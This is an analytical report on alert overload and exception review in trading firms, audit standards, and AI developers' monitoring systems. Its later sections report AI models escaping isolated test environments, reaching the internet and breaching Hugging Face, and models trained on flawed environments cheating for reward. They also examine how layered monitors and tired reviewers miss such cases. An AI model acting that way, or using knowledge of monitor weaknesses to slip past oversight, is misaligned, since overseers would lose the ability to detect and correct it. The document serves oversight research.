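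The length of the list was a strong sign of a mistake. If the trader had entered the order correctly, it would have averaged about $166,000 per stock and totalled less than the $100 million basket limit, so it would probably have set off few size warnings, if any. The FCA also found that a block at 95% of average daily volume would have cancelled every order in the basket. One line stating that all 349 orders were too large for their markets could therefore have replaced several hundred, much as the Siemens pilot grouped alarms with a common cause.

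The list alone does not explain the error. PTE next displayed a "Final Trade Confirmation" showing 291 remaining orders worth about $196 billion in total, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended. The total was visible without scrolling. The trader clicked "OK". Neither regulator explains why, but someone who has just dismissed one pop-up may well treat the next as a formality.

### The teams that were watching

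As the orders entered CitiSmart, 284 alerts appeared within six seconds, each for an order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was understaffed, with a vacancy the firm had failed to fill for a year. Because of planned leave, it had handed the monitoring over at 08:48 to a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders.

The covering desk escalated none of the alerts. It noticed the market falling, called other trading desks, read the newswires and answered clients' questions, but did not connect the fall with the alerts on its own system. The desk would have had less than three seconds per alert to read all 284 before the trader cancelled. But the PRA points out that the system showed they all came from one desk and one trader, so a single phone call would have been enough.

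A separate team, set up in 2018 to watch independently for disorderly markets, was slower still. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, though the FCA's notice describes the filtered alerts as information alerts in one place and as suspensions in another. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 35 minutes after trading began and 20 minutes after the trader cancelled. Nobody replied, and the team followed up four hours later.

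Filtering is a common remedy for too many alerts, though the notices don't include the firm's reason for choosing this filter's settings. The number of alerts was the clearest evidence of how serious the problem was, and dropping 97% of them removed that evidence. Merging the alerts into one with a count of 234 would have reduced the team's reading just as much.

The trader eventually found the error at 09:07, on opening a risk report to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected a position of just over $1 billion but saw one of $800 million in the opposite direction, growing quickly. The trader had looked up this figure, unlike the $196 billion shown in the pop-up.

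### How much false positives explain

The warnings at both firms on the day of each incident reflected real errors. The SEC found that the failed installation had caused Knight's 97 emails, and Citigroup's warnings concerned an erroneous order. Alert fatigue depends on the warnings staff saw on ordinary days, and none of the three regulators reports a false-positive rate.

Staff at Knight may have learned to ignore such emails because most were harmless, or nobody may ever have asked them to read any. The SEC's order doesn't settle which, and wasn't written to do so. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's post on the blog Kitchen Soap, argues that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem, which would have to explain how the accident happened. The explanation that nobody was asked to read the emails is better supported, and in that case making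 them more precise would not have helped.

The Citigroup record contains a little more evidence of fatigue. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly warned of price limits a software release had mistakenly applied to the orders. The loss was minor. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and limit prices. Someone used to seeing it for those reasons might well dismiss it on a morning when the price feed had failed. But this is one trader's remark, made 18 months earlier about a different warning.

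Citigroup's internal auditors found in 2020 that the region's managers for ordinary share trading were not monitoring whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in PTE. A log of these overrides, which are a kind of disposition, might have let the firm measure the problem. If traders were dismissing nearly every pop-up within a second or two, the log would have shown it, and Citigroup could then have found out whether the warnings were mostly false or the traders careless. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' experiment makes it plausible that the warnings were mostly false, but it doesn't show what happened on this desk.

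### What the regulators wanted changed

All three regulators wanted automatic limits that stop an order without relying on anyone's attention. Within two weeks Citigroup had added hard blocks on baskets at $4 billion and on orders at 95% of average daily volume, and had lowered the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

A hard block takes up no reviewer's time, but each false positive stops a legitimate trade, so the limit has to be set at a level that legitimate orders almost never reach. The new basket limit is about 69 times the order the trader meant to place, so a smaller mistake could still get through and depend on someone reading a warning. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator, criticised firms in *Market Access Controls* for using soft blocks in bond trading where the rules required hard ones. But it does not expect soft blocks to disappear. FINRA's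 *Market Access Rule* recommends written steps for staff to follow when an order triggers one, and a process, which Citigroup lacked for its 15% threshold, for returning temporarily raised limits to their original values.

Automatic blocks can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's technology staff switched off some duplicated checks in its order router, and a software bug also disabled the control against repeated orders. In May the router sent an exchange more than a million orders for one stock, at about 600 a second. The disabled control raised no alerts, so the firm's monitoring teams saw nothing, and the exchange discovered the problem. These blocks therefore need regular testing with orders they should stop.

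The regulators' second concern was who has to respond. The SEC wanted Knight to feed the emails into its monitoring and to have clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. At Citigroup, a team was formally responsible for the alerts, but when it was away its work passed to another desk by what the FCA calls "a general understanding". Sending alerts to the right role, as the Siemens pilot did, works only if someone is filling that role when the alerts arrive and knows what they mean. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA later found that other trading firms sometimes poorly defined who owned pre-trade and post-trade controls.

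The third concern was the order of warnings. The PRA describes a May 2018 incident in which Citigroup staff worked through alerts in sequence because their monitoring screen did not rank them by size or urgency. They did not see that an exchange had rejected one half of a paired trade until its closing auction was over, and the firm lost $2.7 million. Citigroup concluded in its own review that the screen should put the largest and most urgent alerts first. Four years later, the pop-up in PTE, a different system, still mixed hard and soft blocks and showed the warning about the whole basket last.

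The FCA criticised Citigroup for letting traders override warnings without scrolling through them. Forcing traders to scroll would help little, since people can scroll through 40 screens of similar lines without reading any. Asking the trader to retype the intended value would have been better, because PTE could then have compared $58 million with the $196 billion in its own confirmation box and blocked the order.

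## What audit standards require once an item is flagged

Nobody at Knight Capital had to act on the 97 emails, but auditors who run software over a company's records have written rules or guidance for the items it flags. Internal auditors, who work for the organisation they check, have the IIA's guide, which is optional. External auditors, who give an opinion on a company's accounts, have binding standards. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets these for companies listed in the United States, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the ones that many other countries use.

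The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) added paragraphs on flagged items. According to the PCAOB's implementation page, they apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so the first audit affected for calendar-year companies is 2026. The IAASB's *Non-Authoritative Support Material Related to Technology* (2023) answers common questions about exceptions found with automated tools. It explains the existing international standards but does not amend them.

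| | The IIA (2025) | PCAOB | IAASB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must auditors investigate every exception? | Advises reviewing potential findings, without a rule | They must investigate, but decide how and how far | They must investigate, but may test a sample |
| May they group or sample exceptions? | Not addressed | May group in some cases, and no ban on sampling | Yes, with a reasonable basis for conclusions about the rest |
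| Who may change a threshold? | No approver named | No rule | The auditor, but not for certain reasons |
| What must they record? | Findings and management's plans to fix them | Enough for an experienced outsider to follow the work | Left to the general standards |

None of the three names someone who must approve a new threshold. Bank supervisors expected more of U.S. Bank, including documented reasons and an independent review. An audit department could easily do the same by recording the old and new values, the reason for the change, the number of exceptions each value would raise, and the name of an approver who doesn't review the exceptions.

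### From exceptions to findings

The IIA's *Continuous Auditing* (2015), the previous edition of the guide, gave a four-step method in which auditors review exceptions, look for the root cause, recommend a remedy, and track management's plan for carrying it out. The 2025 edition applies much the same steps to "findings", which its glossary defines as gaps between the required condition and the actual one.

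The change probably only aligns the guide with the vocabulary of the IIA's 2024 standards. But an exception that a reviewer closes as harmless never becomes a finding, so a department could follow the 2025 steps and keep no record of it. For the 60-day duplicate rule, such a department would record at most the 90 duplicates and none of the 1,998 false positives. Nobody could then recheck a sample of closed exceptions or find out which harmless payments the rule kept flagging.

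Other changes are improvements. Each plan now needs a target completion date as well as an owner. The IIA also now wants auditors to determine whether a change to an automated control was authorised and appropriate. This would catch an administrator who turned off the three-way match at Siemens, but it doesn't cover the auditors' own thresholds. If management runs the monitoring, auditors should review how it controls changes to the monitoring process, which would include its thresholds, but nobody has to do the same when internal auditors change their own.

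The 2025 edition has much more on artificial intelligence and one case study instead of three. It repeats, almost word for word, the 2015 edition's warning about high volumes of flagged transactions and its assurance that the workload will fall. Neither edition explains what to do if the workload doesn't fall, apart from advising auditors to build a few tests around high-level objectives instead of automating every step of an existing audit programme.

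In one of the dropped case studies, auditors compared 210 automated controls with their settings at the last audit and accepted 122 (58%) without testing because nothing had changed. Testing time fell from 6,300 hours to 352. Skipping 58% of the tests would only have cut it to about 2,650 hours, so the other 2,300 hours saved came from somewhere else. The IIA mentions that management's own monitoring did the retesting where possible, which suggests that some of the hours moved to other departments, as with alarm routing.

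### When auditors may refine a test

The IAASB uses "exception" more narrowly than monitoring teams do. An auditor first sets an expectation of what the test should produce. If the result doesn't match, the flagged items are called "outliers", because the test may be flawed. The auditor analyses them, refines the test if necessary, and runs it again. Once the result matches the expectation, the items that still suggest an error are called exceptions, and the auditor has to find out whether each item or group is an error.

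Refining a test nearly always shortens the list, so the reason for doing it matters. The IAASB rules out three reasons:

- reducing the volume of work artificially
- producing the same number of exceptions as last year
- cutting the number of exceptions when the auditor knows the data are poor

An auditor without enough time should revise the audit plan to get the time and staff needed. An external auditor therefore couldn't shorten the duplicate rule's window from 60 days to 20 just because four reviewers can't read 2,088 exceptions. The auditor could narrow the rule after learning that most of the exceptions were rent, because that reason comes from a better understanding of the company. The IIA's guide doesn't place this restriction on internal teams, although shortening the window would miss the same duplicates.

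The duty to follow up also depends on the purpose of the test. If auditors are only assessing where the risks lie, they may not need to investigate every unusual item. In an example from the IAASB, a chart shows unexpectedly high sales of some products in some months. The sales director explains that a new bonus plan rewarded those sales, and the auditor concludes that the risk of fictitious sales has risen. The auditor can then plan tests for that risk without first examining each of those sales.

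The PCAOB requires an audit procedure with more than one purpose to achieve each of them. An auditor with a long list of exceptions therefore can't call the test risk assessment, move on without investigating the flagged items, and also count the test as evidence that the accounts are right.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) calls flagged items "notable items". An extract from its data-analytics guide, which Tysiac presented in the *Journal of Accountancy*, describes a process that auditors "might follow" to address notable items found during risk assessment. The process is optional, but auditors must still document each step as the general standards require. If the analysis doesn't achieve its objectives, they should plan different procedures. The current edition is the *Guide to Audit Data Analytics* (2026).

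### Dismissing 1,700 journal entries together

Suppose an external auditor tests a company's 400,000 journal entries for the year and flags those posted on weekends or holidays. Holiday posting is one of the warning signs in the IIA's remaining case study. The auditor expects about 300 flagged entries but gets 2,000.

Sorting the flagged items by user account shows that 1,700 came from a scheduled program. The program ran on 50 Sundays in the year and charged each of the company's 34 branches its share of the week's freight costs. The auditor had not known about the program, so the expectation was wrong.

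The controller's explanation is a good start, but under PCAOB standards inquiry alone is not sufficient evidence. The auditor therefore reads the program's schedule and its approval, then has software recalculate all 1,700 entries from the weekly freight totals and the agreed shares. The recalculation also checks the accounts, branches and posting times. The auditor then traces the freight totals for ten of the 50 weeks to the carriers' invoices.

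Checking 25 entries picked at random from the 1,700 would be a weaker test than the recalculation. It would almost certainly reveal a mistake in the program that affected every entry. But if someone had used the program's account to post three false entries, the sample would include at least one only about 4% of the time. The recalculation would expose all three unless their amounts and accounts happened to fit the formula. An auditor who treats entries as a group needs to check that each one belongs in it, and software can usually do this with little effort.

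The PCAOB gives a similar example in which exchange rate changes cause all the differences between invoices and payments. Grouping the differences may be appropriate because they follow the customers' contracts and the company has accounted for them correctly. Both conditions matter, because freight charges could come from an approved program and still be recorded in the wrong year.

The auditor also has to decide whether the items point to a weakness in the company's controls. Even if all 1,700 entries are correct, a control could be deficient because several people know the password to the program's account, or because company policy required a second person to approve every entry and nobody approved these.

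The auditor can now exclude the program's entries and rerun the test, or keep them on the list and close them with one disposition. If the entries are excluded, the auditor still needs evidence that they are right, because the IAASB requires evidence about unflagged items too. Closing them as a group is better for later reviewers because the 1,700 entries stay visible.

Under existing PCAOB rules, the record must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand the work, its results and the conclusions. A note such as "System-generated, no issue" would not meet that requirement. A good record would list the 1,700 entry numbers, the cause, the approval, the recalculation, the ten weeks traced to invoices and the person who closed the group. The auditor should also check the program again next year, because somebody may have changed it.

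### The other 300

People posted the remaining 300 entries, and the auditor might divide them as follows:

| Entries | Number | Auditor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | 40 | All 40 |
| Smaller, posted by accounting staff on two weekends during the year-end close | 200 | A random 40 |
| Smaller, with nothing in common | 60 | All 60 |

The 200 year-end entries were all flagged because accountants often work weekends at the end of the year. But somebody chose each amount and account separately, so the auditor can't dismiss them together as they could the freight entries. Testing a representative sample is reasonable. The IAASB suggests dividing exceptions into similar groups by value or by a feature such as the date, and sampling within a group if the sample supports a conclusion about the rest of it.

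The PCAOB warns that grouping may not be appropriate for unrelated items, which is why the auditor opens all 60 of the last group.

If one of the 40 sampled year-end entries is wrong, correcting it isn't enough, because one error in 40 suggests about five among the 200, and there could easily be as many as 20. The auditor would probably examine the other 160, or find out what caused the error and search for other entries with the same cause. An auditor who can't reach a conclusion from the exceptions may have to do different tests on all 400,000 entries.

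Opening all 2,000 entries at 20 minutes each would take 667 hours. Opening the 140 entries in this plan takes 47 hours, and investigating the freight program might take another 16, for a total of 63. Most of the time is saved because the 1,700 entries share a single cause.

### The 398,000 entries nobody flagged

When auditors select particular items to test, the PCAOB requires them to determine whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in the remaining items and, if there is, to test for it. For example, a test for weekend entries will not catch a false entry posted on a Tuesday. The duty is not new, but software makes it easier to forget, because a program that has processed every entry appears to have checked every entry.

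Even a test designed to find errors in the whole population can miss some. A test of recorded sales can't find a sale that nobody recorded, and a technician may have removed odd-looking records before the test ran. Small errors can also add up. If an error of $1 million would matter to investors, so would 400 unnoticed errors of $3,000, which total $1.2 million. Auditors therefore use a lower threshold, called performance materiality, to leave room for errors they don't find. The IAASB says that performance materiality still applies when a tool has tested the whole population.

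### Does testing everything create more work?

An auditor who picks 60 of the 400,000 entries at random has a 74% chance of seeing no weekend entries. Running the software instead produces 2,000 of them, along with a file showing that the firm knew about each one. If one later turns out to be fraudulent, the auditor who ran the software has more to explain than one who sampled, so a cautious firm could reasonably decide not to run the test.

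Auditors raised parts of this objection while the PCAOB was drafting its amendments. Several commenters asked whether they could sample the flagged items or had to test all of them, and one pointed to the cost of investigating what the software finds. The PCAOB's research had already found that some auditors were reluctant to use such analysis because they were unsure how the rules applied. An investor group, by contrast, wanted to make certain tools compulsory, which the board considered outside the project's scope.

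The PCAOB replies that nobody has to use the technology, so firms will bear the costs only if they judge it worthwhile. It also expects clearer duties to make firms less afraid of breaking the rules, which may somewhat increase use of the technology. Analysis can take fewer staff hours than gathering the same evidence by hand, and auditors could spend the time saved on harder questions. The board lets auditors decide how far to follow up on flagged items and allows them to group those items.

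The first point doesn't answer the objection, because the worry is that firms will choose not to use the software. Grouping is a better answer, and in the example it removes 85% of the list, but it works only if the exceptions have something in common. If the 2,000 entries had been unrelated, the auditor would have had to sample them or spend several hundred hours on them. The board pictured such an analysis returning "dozens or even hundreds of items", far fewer than the 367,847 possible duplicates in Texas.

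The comparison also understates the work involved in sampling, which requires follow-up when the sample contains an error. If one of the 60 random entries is wrong, the best estimate is that about 6,700 of the 400,000 are, and the auditor has to deal with that possibility knowing much less about where the errors are.

There is some evidence that firms leave flagged items unresolved. PCAOB inspections have found auditors breaking the standards when they evaluated items from this kind of analysis, although the PCAOB doesn't give a number. It is too early to tell whether the amendments will lead firms to investigate more of these items or run fewer tests.

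The international rules may also change. Many comments the IAASB received on a draft audit evidence standard concerned technology and its terminology, and the board has since published a list of technology issues with proposed actions (IAASB, 2026).

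## Reviewing what monitors flag in deployed AI systems

The auditor of the journal entries could dismiss 1,700 together because one program had posted them. Companies that monitor AI systems have far more items to check, and the harmless ones have much less in common. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both run automated monitors over what their models write and do. In 2026, models being tested at each company gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and both companies then expanded their monitoring.

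### From a score to a person

A monitor scores each session, meaning one conversation with a user or one run of an agent (a model that works through a task by itself with tools such as a web browser). The score comes from a classifier, a program trained to sort cases into types, or from a language model that reads and judges the session. A session that scores above the threshold becomes an exception, which developers call a flag. The system can then block the reply or action, pass the session to another automated check, or ask a person to read it.

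The effect of a false positive depends on how the system responds to the flag. If it blocks the response, a user with a harmless question gets no answer. Running another automated check uses computing power. Human review takes time and lets a stranger read a private conversation.

Developers also have to decide how much of a session the monitor reads at once. Suppose an employee asks an agent to tidy up a customer list, and the agent opens the list, opens the email program and sends a message. Each step is allowed, but together they may mean that the agent has sent the list to an outsider. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that the company built for such cases after a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use. The monitor follows the full sequence of actions and can pause the session and alert the user, who may let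 the model continue if the alarm was false.

This arrangement shares a weakness with Citigroup's pop-up, because the person who decides whether a warning is false is the one who wants the work to go ahead. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less, which it says did not weaken the safeguards. That may well be true, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many interruptions there were before and after the tuning, or how often users told the model to continue, so outsiders can't tell how many of the interruptions it removed were false positives.

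By October OpenAI had a larger system for its internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) divides that system into four layers. The details in the table come from Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Activation probes | Patterns in the model's internal activity | Pass on anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
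| 1. Reviewer model | Recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | Pass on signs of deception or unauthorised action |
| 2. Investigating agent | The agent's whole history | Reconstruct events and run code in isolation |
| 3. Automated investigation (sensitive work only) | The transcript, network logs and other records | Decide whether to alert a person |

The probes take little compute, and OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even though this produces more false alarms. This is the right setting for a first layer because later layers can remove the false alarms. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, bypass the probes and go to the reviewer model.

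### What the developers publish

The main accounts from the summer of 2026 are OpenAI's July post, OpenAI's August *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) from the end of August. The companies measured everything in this table themselves.

| Figure | OpenAI, July and August | Anthropic, August |
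|---|---|---|
| Volume monitored | Types of work covered, no count | Types of work covered, no count |
| Share flagged | Not given | Over 10% of training environments |
| Share that people reviewed | Not given | Not given as a number |
| Share confirmed as real | Not given | Not given |
| False-positive rate | Not given | Not given |
| Time to an alert | Target of 30 minutes | Not given |
| Cost | About 20% of the computing power used by the monitored work | Not given |

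None of these figures describes customers' conversations. OpenAI's 20% is for internal research, and the company did not disclose how much of its total computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic's 10% is for the exercises it trains models on. Its released models also have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, but the August post doesn't include their block rate or error rate.

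Business Today's October article *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which a model in training reached the live internet. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed a July incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the replay, the new monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

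These results are encouraging, and a person who opens an alert after three minutes probably doesn't have a long queue. But they concern two known incidents, and a monitor that also raised a hundred false alerts that week could have produced the same times. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay. It also reports that OpenAI admitted its monitors for this kind of behaviour were not running on the evaluations in which the July incident began, so better precision or a lower threshold would not have helped there.

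### Anthropic's queue of training environments

Anthropic's clearest account of exception overload concerns training rather than deployment. Its models learn partly in reinforcement learning environments, which set a task and reward success. A faulty environment can reward cheating, so automated monitors check the environments and people decide what to do with the flagged ones. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and new faults were appearing faster than staff could remove or fix them.

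In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged over 10% of the environments in use, and reinstated those only after someone had fixed them. Few of the organisations in the earlier cases could stop new items arriving while they caught up. An AI developer can pause the intake of training material, but not its customers' conversations.

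Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training longer. It doesn't say how often this happened, or whether the reviewers were rushed, discounted flags because most were wrong, or simply made mistakes. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects that working more closely with the environments' owners will make the monitors more precise.

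To see what flawed training environments could do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the model was willing to take potentially harmful actions to get a high score, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that wrongly dismissing a flag can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much harm a few flawed environments do among many sound ones, because the test concentrated the flawed ones.

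Under OpenAI's August rule, monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false. This differs from Knight Capital, where an unread email changed nothing.

Stopping a training run unless reviewers conclusively find the flag false in time is a better default, but it means that false positives take up staff time and can interrupt sound runs. If there were 20 false pages a day, and each took one person from each of the three teams half an hour, they would use 30 hours of staff time. If the teams cleared 16 in time, the other four would stop sound runs. The quickest way to keep a run going is to decide that the flag is false, as some of Anthropic's reviewers wrongly did. Much therefore depends on how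 strictly reviewers apply the word "conclusively", especially when they are paged at night.

### Ten million sessions a day

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million sessions a day, 10 of which are seriously harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful sessions and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. That monitor would be far more accurate than any of the duplicate-payment rules in the earlier examples.

On an average day, the monitor flags 9.9 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is about 0.1%. If a person needs ten minutes to read a session, reviewing the flags takes 1,668 hours a day, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. The service also runs at weekends, so if each person reviews for 140 hours a month, as in the first example, the developer would need almost 360 reviewers.

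Each of the 208 reviewers would open 48 flags a day and see a real one about once every 21 working days. Auditors became less skeptical when false positives were common, and these reviewers would probably become less alert too.

Half the flags would be real only if the monitor wrongly flagged about one harmless session in a million, a thousand times fewer than it does. The developer could instead block all 10,010 flagged sessions automatically, without reviewers. That would refuse 10,000 harmless users a day, which is only 0.1% of the traffic and may be acceptable for questions about building weapons. But the developer would then learn whether the blocks were right only from users who complained.

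If 10% of Anthropic's training environments were faulty, 99% of the same monitor's flags on them would be correct. Good results on training material are therefore weak evidence of how a monitor will perform on customers' conversations, where harm is much rarer.

### Adding a second model

A second, slower model that reads the flags first would make most of the 208 reviewers unnecessary. If it passes on 95% of the harmful sessions it reads and 1% of the harmless ones, about 109 flags a day reach people, including 9.4 harmful sessions. Precision rises to 8.6%, close to the share of U.S. Bank's look-back alerts that led to reports, and two or three people can review the flags.

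That 1% is the weak point in the calculation. A developer might have measured it on ordinary sessions, but the second model receives only the 10,000 that the first flagged, such as a nurse asking about fatal doses, a novelist plotting a poisoning, or a student doing homework on computer viruses. If both models learned from similar examples, the second is likely to make the same mistakes as the first. The last column below assumes that the second model passes on 30% of these harder cases.

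| Each day | No second model | Second model, separate errors | Second model, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that people read | 10,010 | 109 | 3,009 |
| Harmful sessions among them | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | 208 | 2 to 3 | 63 |

A developer can test whether the two models make the same mistakes before relying on the second. Suppose people collect 1,000 harmless but suspicious-looking sessions and run both models on all of them. The first flags 200 and the second flags 100. If their errors were unrelated, about 20 sessions would be on both lists. If 80 are, the second model is passing on 40% of the first one's mistakes instead of 10%. Labelling the 1,000 sessions would take people about 167 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read every flag from one day.

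Shared errors also affect the harmful sessions that the first model misses. OpenAI's random 5% sample is a sound idea here because it sends the next layer some of the sessions that the probes passed, drawn from all unflagged sessions rather than only those just under the threshold. For the chatbot, 5% would be about 500,000 sessions a day. A monitor with a true recall of 99% would miss one harmful session every ten days, and the sample would include one about every 200 days. If recall had fallen unnoticed to 50%, the sample would include a missed session about every four days, but a second model that makes the same errors would miss it too.

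The sample also adds work for reviewers. If the second model wrongly flagged one ordinary session in 1,000, it would produce 500 more flags a day, more than four times the 109 already waiting for review.

The layers complement each other most when they use different evidence. OpenAI's probes examine a model's internal activity, the reviewer model reads its words and actions, and the last layer compares the transcript with network logs. A log can establish whether an agent connected to an outside computer, even if the agent gives a reasonable-sounding explanation. A conversation about poisons leaves no such record, so I expect extra layers to help less with chatbots than with agents.

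### Whether cheap review removes the limit

A model can read 10,010 sessions in minutes and doesn't get tired, so the shortage of reviewers that caused most of the trouble at U.S. Bank matters much less. In the favourable column, automated review cuts the staff by about 99% while losing only one harmful session every two days.

If OpenAI's 20% applied to the chatbot, monitoring its 10 million sessions would take as much computing as serving another 2 million. A developer could reduce the computing needed by using a smaller reviewer model or having it read less of each session, but either choice would affect recall, much as a bank's staffing affected its alert thresholds.

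People also remain responsible for decisions such as suspending a customer, stopping a training run or calling the police. The developer must choose how many flags reach them, and with three reviewers it will be tempted to set the second model's threshold so that about 109 flags a day get through. U.S. Bank made the same kind of choice with a single threshold. With two thresholds, a low first one can look generous and hide how high the second one is.

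Checking the second model is harder than checking a tired employee. It closes about 9,900 flags a day, and about one in 20,000 closed flags is a harmful session. A person reading closed flags at random would need about 3,300 hours to find one, and samples as small as U.S. Bank's would almost never contain one. When real cases are this rare, a developer has to plant test cases and count how many the whole system catches.

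Planted cases test a monitor only on problems that someone thought to invent, and replayed incidents, like the errors that researchers planted in the hospital group's purchases, test it only on problems that are already known. OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. It had built those safeguards after seeing the same incidents, so they should do well on that test and may do worse on something nobody has seen.

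Users' reactions can provide some of the evidence that monitors miss. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that the model has failed them. This could catch harm that no one wrote a test for, provided the user is the one harmed. It would miss cases where the model helps a user commit a crime, because that user would seem satisfied.

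The models under review are improving too. Anthropic wrote in its assessment of the summer's incidents that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance, and that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment that severe. If a developer could show that its automated reviewer is accurate on difficult cases, review would no longer be limited by people's time. So far, people have to establish this accuracy using labelled examples, which automated review was supposed to make unnecessary.

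### What the law and OpenAI's proposal ask for

The EU AI Act requires monitoring of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, following a written plan. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and to keep its logs for at least six months. If the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, the organisation must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

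Neither article applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Neither requires anyone to disclose a monitor's precision, backlog or threshold changes. A provider could put these in its plan, and an authority could ask about them, but the provider doesn't have to publish the plan. Article 15 does require providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, which would cover the software that screens applicants but not a separate monitor that checks it for mistakes.

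A general chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk category. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including tracking and reporting serious incidents. OpenAI has a governance framework for these models and for the frontier models covered by California's transparency act. A company can report only the incidents it notices, so a monitor with poor recall would lead to fewer reports.

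OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI thinks structured safety documentation should be compulsory before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

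According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the proposal asks developers for live monitoring with high recall, priority alerts that page someone and automatically pause the run, and transcripts that nobody can alter. The automatic pause is stricter than the August rule, which left the pause to staff. These transcripts would let an investigator recheck a flag months later, especially if they also recorded who closed it and why.

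High recall alone is a poor requirement, though, because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. A safety case would also need the number of flags, the share that were real and the hours available to review them. The newspaper's list omits precision, backlogs and threshold changes. The guidelines also cover only training, not use of the finished model by staff or customers. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and reported that OpenAI now monitored its frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings.

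### What a promise of continuous monitoring should disclose

For its Astra model, OpenAI promises "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. A company could keep this promise about coverage while leaving most of the flags unread. The following list is inferred from the cases in auditing, banking and trading, and no law or standard described in this report requires the items on it.

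| Disclose | Because |
|---|---|
| What the monitor covered, and when it was off | Citigroup's disabled control raised no alerts, and an exchange found the fault |
| Flags raised, closed by software, and opened by people | An empty queue can come from a threshold that misses more |
| Share of opened flags that were real, and what "real" means | Texas auditors found 9% by number but 0.6% by value |
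| Recall, and who chose the test cases | Planted errors can flatter a method |
| Unread flags and the age of the oldest | A backlog can reach three months within a year |
| Each threshold change, with its reason and its approver | U.S. Bank set limits to suit its staff and recorded other reasons |
| Results of rechecking closed flags | Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags |

Two disclosures from Anthropic show why the first and fourth rows matter. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity writer, the company revealed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise a past rating of chemical and biological risk. In April, three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company corrected it to clarify that red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat a safeguard, had covered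 only one key component of the monitoring system. Both disclosures count in Anthropic's favour, but a reader who had seen only the earlier version of either would have thought the monitoring stronger than it was.

A monthly statement for the invented chatbot could be as short as this. The monitor scored 300 million sessions, missing only those during a 40-minute outage on the 9th, and flagged 300,300. A second model closed about 297,000 of these. People read all of the other 3,280 and confirmed 282 as harmful. The two models together caught 188 of 200 planted cases. On the 17th the head of safety raised the second model's threshold because school chemistry questions were causing false positives, which cut the flags reaching people from about 125 a day to about 92.

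Readers could work out from this that one in 12 of the flags people opened was real, and that the monitor misses roughly 6% of cases of the kinds of harm its owner tested for. They could also ask how many planted cases the monitor caught before and after the 17th, since a fall would suggest that the new threshold was filtering out harmful cases as well as school chemistry questions.

Developers may object that such statements would help people stay under the threshold. That is a fair reason to keep the threshold values and the planted cases secret, but not the counts. Developers could give the secret parts to a regulator or an outside auditor, who would also need the staffing plan and the minutes of the meeting that changed the threshold. At U.S. Bank, the regulator could not tell from the alert targets alone that the bank had based them on staffing.
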